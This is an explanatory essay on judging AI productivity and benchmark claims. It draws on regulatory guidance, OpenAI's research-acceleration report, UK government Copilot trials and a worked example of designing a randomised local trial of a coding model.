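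The FTC's rule requires a company to have evidence for its claims, but usually not to publish it. The rule also doesn't cover vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. "Solves 80% of coding tasks" is specific enough to need evidence, but a company could argue that "our most capable model yet" is not. A company worried about lawsuits might make its claims vaguer instead of adding the conditions.

Official guidance is more detailed than the law, but it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST also wants to hear from buyers who rely on such reports. A companion document, AI 800-3, explains statistical methods for stating uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University asked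 NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal in AI 800-2, because the draft focuses on what models can do and accuracy alone isn't enough.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), covers more of what a buyer needs. It recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose, the context of use it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits, and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes that almost every evaluation include confidence intervals.

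User trials are only beginning to appear in official guidance. The International Network, which has ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, excludes them from its best-practice document and refers readers to the research organisation RAND. But NIST is inviting comments on a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, until February 22, 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Safety researchers often use "uplift" for the help that AI gives someone with a dangerous task, but the same trial methods could measure how much AI helps an engineer.

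### OpenAI's report on its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents and includes some of the data that release announcements usually omit. OpenAI presents the data as evidence of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, and wants the law to require companies to track this progress publicly. The requirement would be intended to address risk, but it would also produce evidence about productivity.

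Several of the figures measure how much the researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The research organisation also ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

The 3.1 measures an input to the research, agent time, so it would double if the agents took twice as long over the same tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that the extra agent time produces 3.1 times as much research.

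The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to a measure of output. In August it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power also grew a lot over this period, so agents may explain only part of the increase. It also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with any of these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

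The most useful part is a chart of success rates by task length. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

That finding changes what a success rate means. If agents succeed at 60% of such tasks and people intervene in 55% of those successes, the agents complete only 27% of the tasks on their own. The 33% they complete with help may still be worth delegating if a correction takes the researcher five minutes, but probably not if it takes half a day. OpenAI reports how often people intervened but not how long the interventions took.

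The chart also excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 50 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were uncertain, the chart would show a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. OpenAI doesn't give the share of uncertain tasks or say how often people agreed with the classifier. Success rates can also rise through selection, as researchers learn which tasks to delegate.

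Above all, OpenAI doesn't estimate what its researchers would have achieved without agents, so the report gives no estimate of the user-level effect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had proposed 14 metrics six months earlier, several of which would fill the gaps.

| Missing from OpenAI's report | Metric proposed by Chan and colleagues | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
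| What researchers would achieve without agents | Randomised comparison of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI | Recruiting skilled participants |
| Time spent checking and correcting | Automatic tracking of how researchers spend their time | Staff privacy |
| Faults that people find later | Share of AI-produced work with defects, by how closely people reviewed it | Tracking each piece of work over time |
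| Whether the extra experiments lead to better models | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed test score | Running new tests on models of different sizes |

The last metric would also capture progress unrelated to agents, so it would be most informative alongside the randomised comparison. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics for this reason. They also recommend comparing safety teams with other teams, which OpenAI didn't do.

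Publishing a metric doesn't commit a company to act on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now report several kinds of metric that Chan and colleagues proposed, but that neither has named a value at which it would limit automation.

### The Model B line, rewritten

A conditional version of the Model B line can use the figures from the task-level table and add a small user trial. All the numbers are invented. Model A is the company's previous model.

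> On 100 coding tasks from private Python and JavaScript projects, Model B passed the hidden tests on 80, compared with 60 for Model A (95% interval for the gain: 10 to 30 points). It passed 54 of the 60 short bug fixes, up from 45, and 26 of the 40 changes across several files, up from 15. The projects' maintainers would have merged 40 of Model B's patches unchanged, compared with 30 of Model A's (interval: 1 point lower to 21 points higher). In the same review, they accepted 70% of patches written by people. Each model had one attempt per task in the same command-line harness, at high effort, with no internet access and a limit of 60 minutes. The average cost per task was $2.40 for Model B and $1.80 for Model A. All tasks date from after both models' training data ended. In a randomised trial, 80 professional developers who already used Model A fixed short bugs in 8% less time with Model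 B (interval: 18% less to 3% more). We had decided beforehand not to claim a time saving if the interval included zero, so we are not claiming one. We estimate that changes across several files take longer to delegate to Model B than to do by hand. We have not tested Model B with people who are new to AI tools.

The intervals depend on how often the two models' results differed on the same task. Suppose only Model B passed the hidden tests on 26 tasks, and only Model A on 6. The standard error of the difference is √(26 + 6 − 20²/100)/100, or about 5.3 points, which gives an interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. Suppose also that the maintainers accepted only Model B's patch on 20 tasks, and only Model A's on 10. The standard error is about 5.4 points, and the interval just includes zero. The company has good evidence that Model B passes more tests, but not that it produces more usable work.

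The practice of deciding before the trial comes from STREAM, which expects developers to state what would prove them wrong. It stops the company from later searching the results for a group of users or tasks where the saving happens to look convincing.

A headline has room for only the most important conditions: "Model B passes hidden tests on 80% of our private coding tasks, up from 60%. Maintainers would merge half of those patches unchanged." The rest can go directly below, with results for each task in a linked file. If a journalist copies only the headline, readers will still learn that a patch can pass the tests without being ready to merge.

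### Objections to fuller disclosure

Companies can reasonably keep some things secret. Details of a training method could help competitors, and publishing test questions risks contamination. But the Model B statement reveals very little about how the company built the model. The number of attempts, the maintainers' verdicts and the users' experience are facts about the test.

When a detail really is sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted institutions and the developer. These approaches work better for some facts than others, and METR's redacted review of Anthropic shows that readers may still have to take the most important evidence on trust.

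Some reluctance comes more from marketing than from secrecy. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may omit weak benchmark results. They also point out that a trial in which people with AI did much better than AI alone could undermine claims about autonomous agents. Buyers would want to see that result because it would show that the agent still needs skilled staff.

Cost is a stronger objection to user trials than to better reporting. The company already knows its harness, effort setting and number of attempts, so publishing them costs almost nothing. Maintainers' reviews cost more, and many small companies couldn't afford a trial with 80 developers. Dhar and colleagues accept this and argue that a template shouldn't force companies to run expensive evaluations. A small company can still inform readers by writing "we have not measured the effect on users".

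A lack of money doesn't seem to be the main reason for poor reporting, either. In the audit of 23 releases, open-weight models averaged 2.47 out of 5 for transparency, while closed models, which include those of the richest AI companies, averaged 0.75. The audit is limited evidence because it measured only the disclosure of languages and contamination tests, though those disclosures cost little.

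The speed of releases is another difficulty. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams that test models and write reports under intense time pressure. A user trial can take months, and the company may have released another model by the time the results are ready. A standard template should save time, because staff don't have to decide what to include for each release. The company can also publish the test results at launch and add the trial results later, as long as it makes no claim about users in the meantime.

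Some trials could finish before launch. Delaney notes that leading developers use their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. In those weeks, a developer could run a trial similar to METR's comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, which needed only eight hours of active work from each participant. The developer's own staff would be unusual users, and the developer would have to state this in the release.

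The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will read the details. Few customers have probably read one of Anthropic's long system cards from beginning to end. Reuel and colleagues interviewed policy staff who wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical results. Evaluation Cards therefore have a plain-language summary for these readers and a research view with all the settings. But a summary on a separate website won't help someone who sees only the announcement, so the main conditions need to be in the headline.

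Even widely available information may not change what companies do. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark in release announcements came after the report, so developers evidently didn't expect to lose customers by using it.

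## Judging a release claim before acting on it

Buyers, managers, officials and journalists often have to act on a claim before anyone supplies the missing details. The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, provide examples of all four groups. Several public bodies tried it, and their headline estimates of the time saved ranged from about 12 to 43 minutes per person per day.

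### Four government trials of one product

The best-known figure, an average of 26 minutes saved per day, comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Twenty thousand staff in 12 organisations had Copilot for the last three months of 2024. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey and picked a band for the time they saved each day, from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. The service calculated the average from the midpoint of each band, counting the top band as 60 minutes. The experiment had no comparison group, and the service couldn't establish what people did with the time they saved.

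Respondents were probably keener on Copilot than the other licence holders. About 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days, but only 2% of respondents said they hadn't used it at all. If the respondents' estimates were right and everyone else saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade was one of the 12 organisations and evaluated its own 1,000 licences. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 of its staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and estimating how long it would have taken without. The evaluators counted the time as a loss if staff hadn't used the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours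 on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The rule is harsh on new tasks, since some may have been worth doing.

Multiplying the adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of tasks gives about two hours per person for the week, or 24 minutes a day. This estimate from the department's diaries is close to the 26 minutes, though both figures are based on what users believed.

To check those beliefs, the department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

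| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few to establish any of these differences. But anyone who had measured only how long the slides took to make would have reported a 42% time saving, even though the slides were mostly wrong.

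The department found no evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. It added that measuring productivity had not been a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on the question.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The estimate was 10 to 12 minutes before the evaluators adjusted for interest in AI. They had planned this adjustment in advance, and reasoned that enthusiasts may spend longer on some tasks anyway. However, they asked users to recall their earlier interest only after months with Copilot, which may have biased their answers, so a careful reader would quote both figures.

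The 19 minutes is also an average over eight kinds of task, with estimates ranging from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. Comparing the 19 minutes with the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes as if both were a person's total saving would be a mistake.

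HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. The time savings staff reported came to about 60 minutes a week after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey. Random allocation prevents enthusiastic volunteers from dominating the results, but the savings are still based on users' own estimates.

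### A buyer choosing a tool

The largest estimate led to the largest purchase. In October 2025 a government press release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, announced that Copilot could save National Health Service (NHS) staff an average of 43 minutes a day. More than 30,000 people in 90 NHS organisations had taken part in the trial. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) said that the savings were self-reported, which the press release didn't make clear. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* repeated the 43-minute figure when it announced licences for 505,000 staff. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, valued the deal at about £120 million.

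The evidence appears to have been much thinner than the size of the trial suggested. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* relays a report in the magazine *Private Eye*, based on a freedom of information request. By this account, the 43 minutes came from 86 case studies that the participating organisations submitted themselves. The document that gave this figure also gave savings of 33 minutes a day and of 4 hours a month. Accenture, the consultancy that wrote it, sells Copilot installations.

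A buyer could have found problems in the press release with simple arithmetic. It equated 43 minutes a day with five weeks a year, which is right only for someone who works all 260 weekdays. It also said a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month, but not how many users that meant. If it meant the 100,000 users on which the NHS based its cost estimate, each would save 4 hours a month, or about 12 minutes a day. The projected saving of 83,333 hours on note-taking is exactly five minutes for each of a million online meetings, so it looks like an assumed saving per meeting multiplied by the number of meetings.

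The purchase may still have been sensible. Each licence cost about £240. If an hour of staff time costs, say, £20, a licence pays for itself after saving 12 hours, which takes about three months at 12 minutes a day. This leaves out training and assumes staff use the saved time well. But a buyer who rejected Copilot just because the 43-minute figure was poorly supported could also have lost money. HMRC's estimate was much lower, but it has bought 32,000 licences and plans to have 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*.

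NHS England expected to finish rolling out Copilot by October 2026. If it had given licences to hospital trusts in random order, the trusts still waiting would have served as a comparison group at little extra cost.

A launch table can mislead buyers who are choosing between models. Anthropic's 2024 launch table for Claude 3 Opus showed the model ahead of GPT-4, and many readers concluded that it was much better than the GPT-4 then on sale. Chan found that the GPT-4 scores dated from March 2023. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had a score. But Chan also found Opus slightly better in use, especially for coding and creative writing, so a buyer who ignored the table might have missed the better model.

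### A manager planning staff

Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day, so a manager with 50 staff might conclude that she needs three fewer people. She would be right only if her staff really save that time, and if she can reorganize the work so that the minutes saved across 50 people cover the work of three.

In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, 89% of the users who answered a question about the saved time had spent it on other tasks, and about 60% had used it to improve their work or plan ahead. Some staff interviewed by the Department for Business and Trade had used it for more strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. Six colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in productivity among those who had it. None of this frees up three posts, though it may be good for the staff and the quality of their work. Faster work can also create more reviewing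 for someone else, as the study of 718 companies found with software.

Before changing a staffing plan, the manager needs a count of finished work, such as cases closed per week or the length of the backlog, from teams with and without the tool.

A department's average output can hide a large gain in one team, so waiting for the whole department's output to rise would be too cautious. In the observed sessions, people with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and in less than a third of the time. If a larger trial confirmed even half of that saving, it would change the staffing of a team that mostly summarises reports. It would not change the staffing of the legal team, because the department's legal and policy staff found Copilot less suitable for their work, which depends on exact wording and context.

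### An official or forecaster

On 2 June 2025, before the full report had appeared, a minister told MPs in a written statement that the trial in which civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day with Copilot had used a "robust" method (UK Parliament, 2025). The method could show that thousands of civil servants liked Copilot and believed it saved them time, but not that the government got more done. The Government Digital Service itself advised readers to consult other research on what such savings are worth. Microsoft later described the 26 minutes as nearly two weeks a year per person and "a significant productivity boost when scaled across the public workforce".

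Release claims can also reassure officials too easily. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five parts of planning a biological weapon. Chan recounts that students did better with it on three parts and experts on all five, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. It treated the parts as five separate questions and applied a stricter standard of proof to each. Chan argues that they were stages of a single task and the combined improvement was significant. An official who read only the conclusion could have mistaken a cautious statistical choice for evidence that the model gave no help.

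A forecast can depend more on what a number measures than on how large it is. Greenblatt's forecast for AI that automates coding would move from four years away to 1.3 years away if Anthropic's 4x referred to one kind of speed-up, but it would move much less if the 4x referred to another.

### A journalist writing the headline

ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* opens by reporting that the pilot "has saved civil servants nearly half an hour's work per day", which presents the civil servants' own estimate as a measurement. "Civil servants estimate that Copilot saves them 26 minutes a day" would have been just as short.

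Three months later, Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) covered the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation under a headline containing the phrase "no productivity improvement". The line below it correctly stated that the evaluation "did not find evidence" of an improvement. Anyone who saw only the two headlines would think the trials had contradicted each other, although their estimates of time saved were almost identical.

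Office Watch overcorrects in a different way, with a headline claiming that "the real number is 12". It supports this with HMRC's 12 minutes, which it calls carefully measured, and the 4 hours a month in the NHS document. But HMRC's figure also started from what users reported, and the NHS figure comes from the document that Office Watch criticises. The estimate of 12 minutes isn't necessarily right just because it is the smallest.

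### Eight questions for any claim

The table gives examples of good and bad answers. Some of the good ones come from the rewritten Model B announcement.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What increased? | Patches that maintainers would merge, from 30 to 40 out of 100 | "4x more productive" |
| Compared with what? | The previous model, in the same harness | A rival's score from a year earlier |
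| Under what conditions? | One attempt, high effort, no internet access, $2.40 per task | The best score at any setting |
| On which tasks? | 60 short bug fixes and 40 larger changes, reported separately | "Everyday tasks" |
| Who measured it, and how? | Researchers timed the work, and reviewers didn't know who had used AI | A company that sells the product collected success stories |
| Who or what is missing? | The number invited, the number who took part, and the tasks they held back | An average of whoever replied |
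| How uncertain is it? | 8% less time, with an interval from 18% less to 3% more | "43 minutes per day or more" |
| How old is it? | A test of the version now on sale | A trial of a version that has since been replaced |

Without answers to the first two questions, the reader doesn't know what the claim means and should treat it as advertising. If a later question is unanswered, the reader has reason to trust the number less or to find out the answer locally. In Chan's experience, specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct, so a reader can usually accept the score and question the conclusion drawn from it.

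The same questions apply to sceptical claims. The claim that "AI makes developers 19% slower" satisfies most of them because it comes from a randomised trial, but it fails the last one.

The number of good answers a reader needs depends on the decision. A plausible claim and a week of use may be enough to justify buying ten monthly subscriptions, which are easy to cancel, but buying half a million licences warrants a proper trial.

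### Running a local trial

Suppose a company's developers use Model A, and the company wants to know whether Model B would save them time. It could run a trial like this:

1. Decide on the smallest saving that would justify switching, and write it down.
2. Have the developers list real tasks and forecast how long each will take.
3. Assign each task to Model A or Model B at random, after the developer has defined it.
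4. Time the work until someone accepts it, including review and corrections.
5. Compare all the tasks as assigned, even if the developer gave up on the model halfway.

When a company tests a new model against one it already uses, as in METR's comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, nobody has to work without AI, so developers have less reason to hold back tasks. A company that doesn't yet use AI would compare the new model with no AI, and should count the tasks that developers refuse to submit.

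The number of tasks depends mainly on how much their lengths vary. Task times are lopsided, with many short tasks and a few very long ones, so it is better to work with their logarithms. This also turns a percentage saving into a fixed difference. If the logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 0.8, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. The number of tasks needed in each group is then

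n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / (ln r)²

where r is the time with the new tool divided by the time with the old one. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the tools are equally fast. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means that it will detect a real saving of the chosen size four times out of five. For a 20% cut, r is 0.8 and ln r is −0.223, so n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.0498 ≈ 200.

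| True cut in time | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 900 |
| 20% | about 200 |
| 30% | about 80 |
| 50% | about 21 |

A small trial can therefore confirm a large saving but will probably miss a modest one. If the real saving is 20% and the company tries only 21 tasks per group, it has about a 15% chance of a statistically significant result. To be significant, the measured saving would have to be at least 38%, almost twice the real one. Finding no significant saving in such a trial doesn't show that the tool is useless, and a large measured saving probably overstates what the company will get in practice.

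Even with 200 tasks per group, a measured saving of 20% would have an interval from about 6% to 32%, so a budget that works only if the saving is at least 20% is too optimistic.

Repeated tasks from the same person aren't independent, which raises these numbers. A fast developer is fast on most of her tasks, so her tenth task adds less information than the first task of someone new. If the trial gives each person only one of the tools, the company should multiply the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. With ten tasks each and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. Detecting a 20% cut then takes about 560 tasks, or 56 people, in each group.

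If each person uses both tools, differences in how fast people work largely cancel out. But people also differ in how much a tool helps them, so the number of people still matters. For example, four hundred tasks from one developer would give a very precise estimate of how much Model B helps her, but almost no evidence of how much it helps her colleagues.

Adjusting for the forecasts from step 2 can again reduce the number of tasks needed. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the actual times (on the logarithmic scale), the adjustment removes 36% of the variance and reduces the tasks needed per group from 200 to about 130.

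Time alone would have made Copilot's slides look like a success. The company should also record:

- quality, scored by someone who doesn't know which tool produced the work
- review time, including the time of colleagues who didn't take part in the trial
- rework, such as faults that people find in the following month
- cost per task, including failed attempts
- outputs that nobody used, and tasks that people did only because they had the tool.

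In the Model B example, the new model costs $0.60 more per task. That equals 36 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, so the model's price should hardly affect the decision. An extra ten minutes of review by a senior colleague would matter far more.

A company can't repeat a trial of 400 tasks for every release. Chan suggests keeping a set of representative problems that current models can't help with and trying each new model on them, which takes an afternoon. If a new model solves several of the problems, a full trial is probably worth running. If it solves none, it may still be faster or cheaper on routine work. When the claimed saving is large, the company can check it with a few dozen ordinary tasks.
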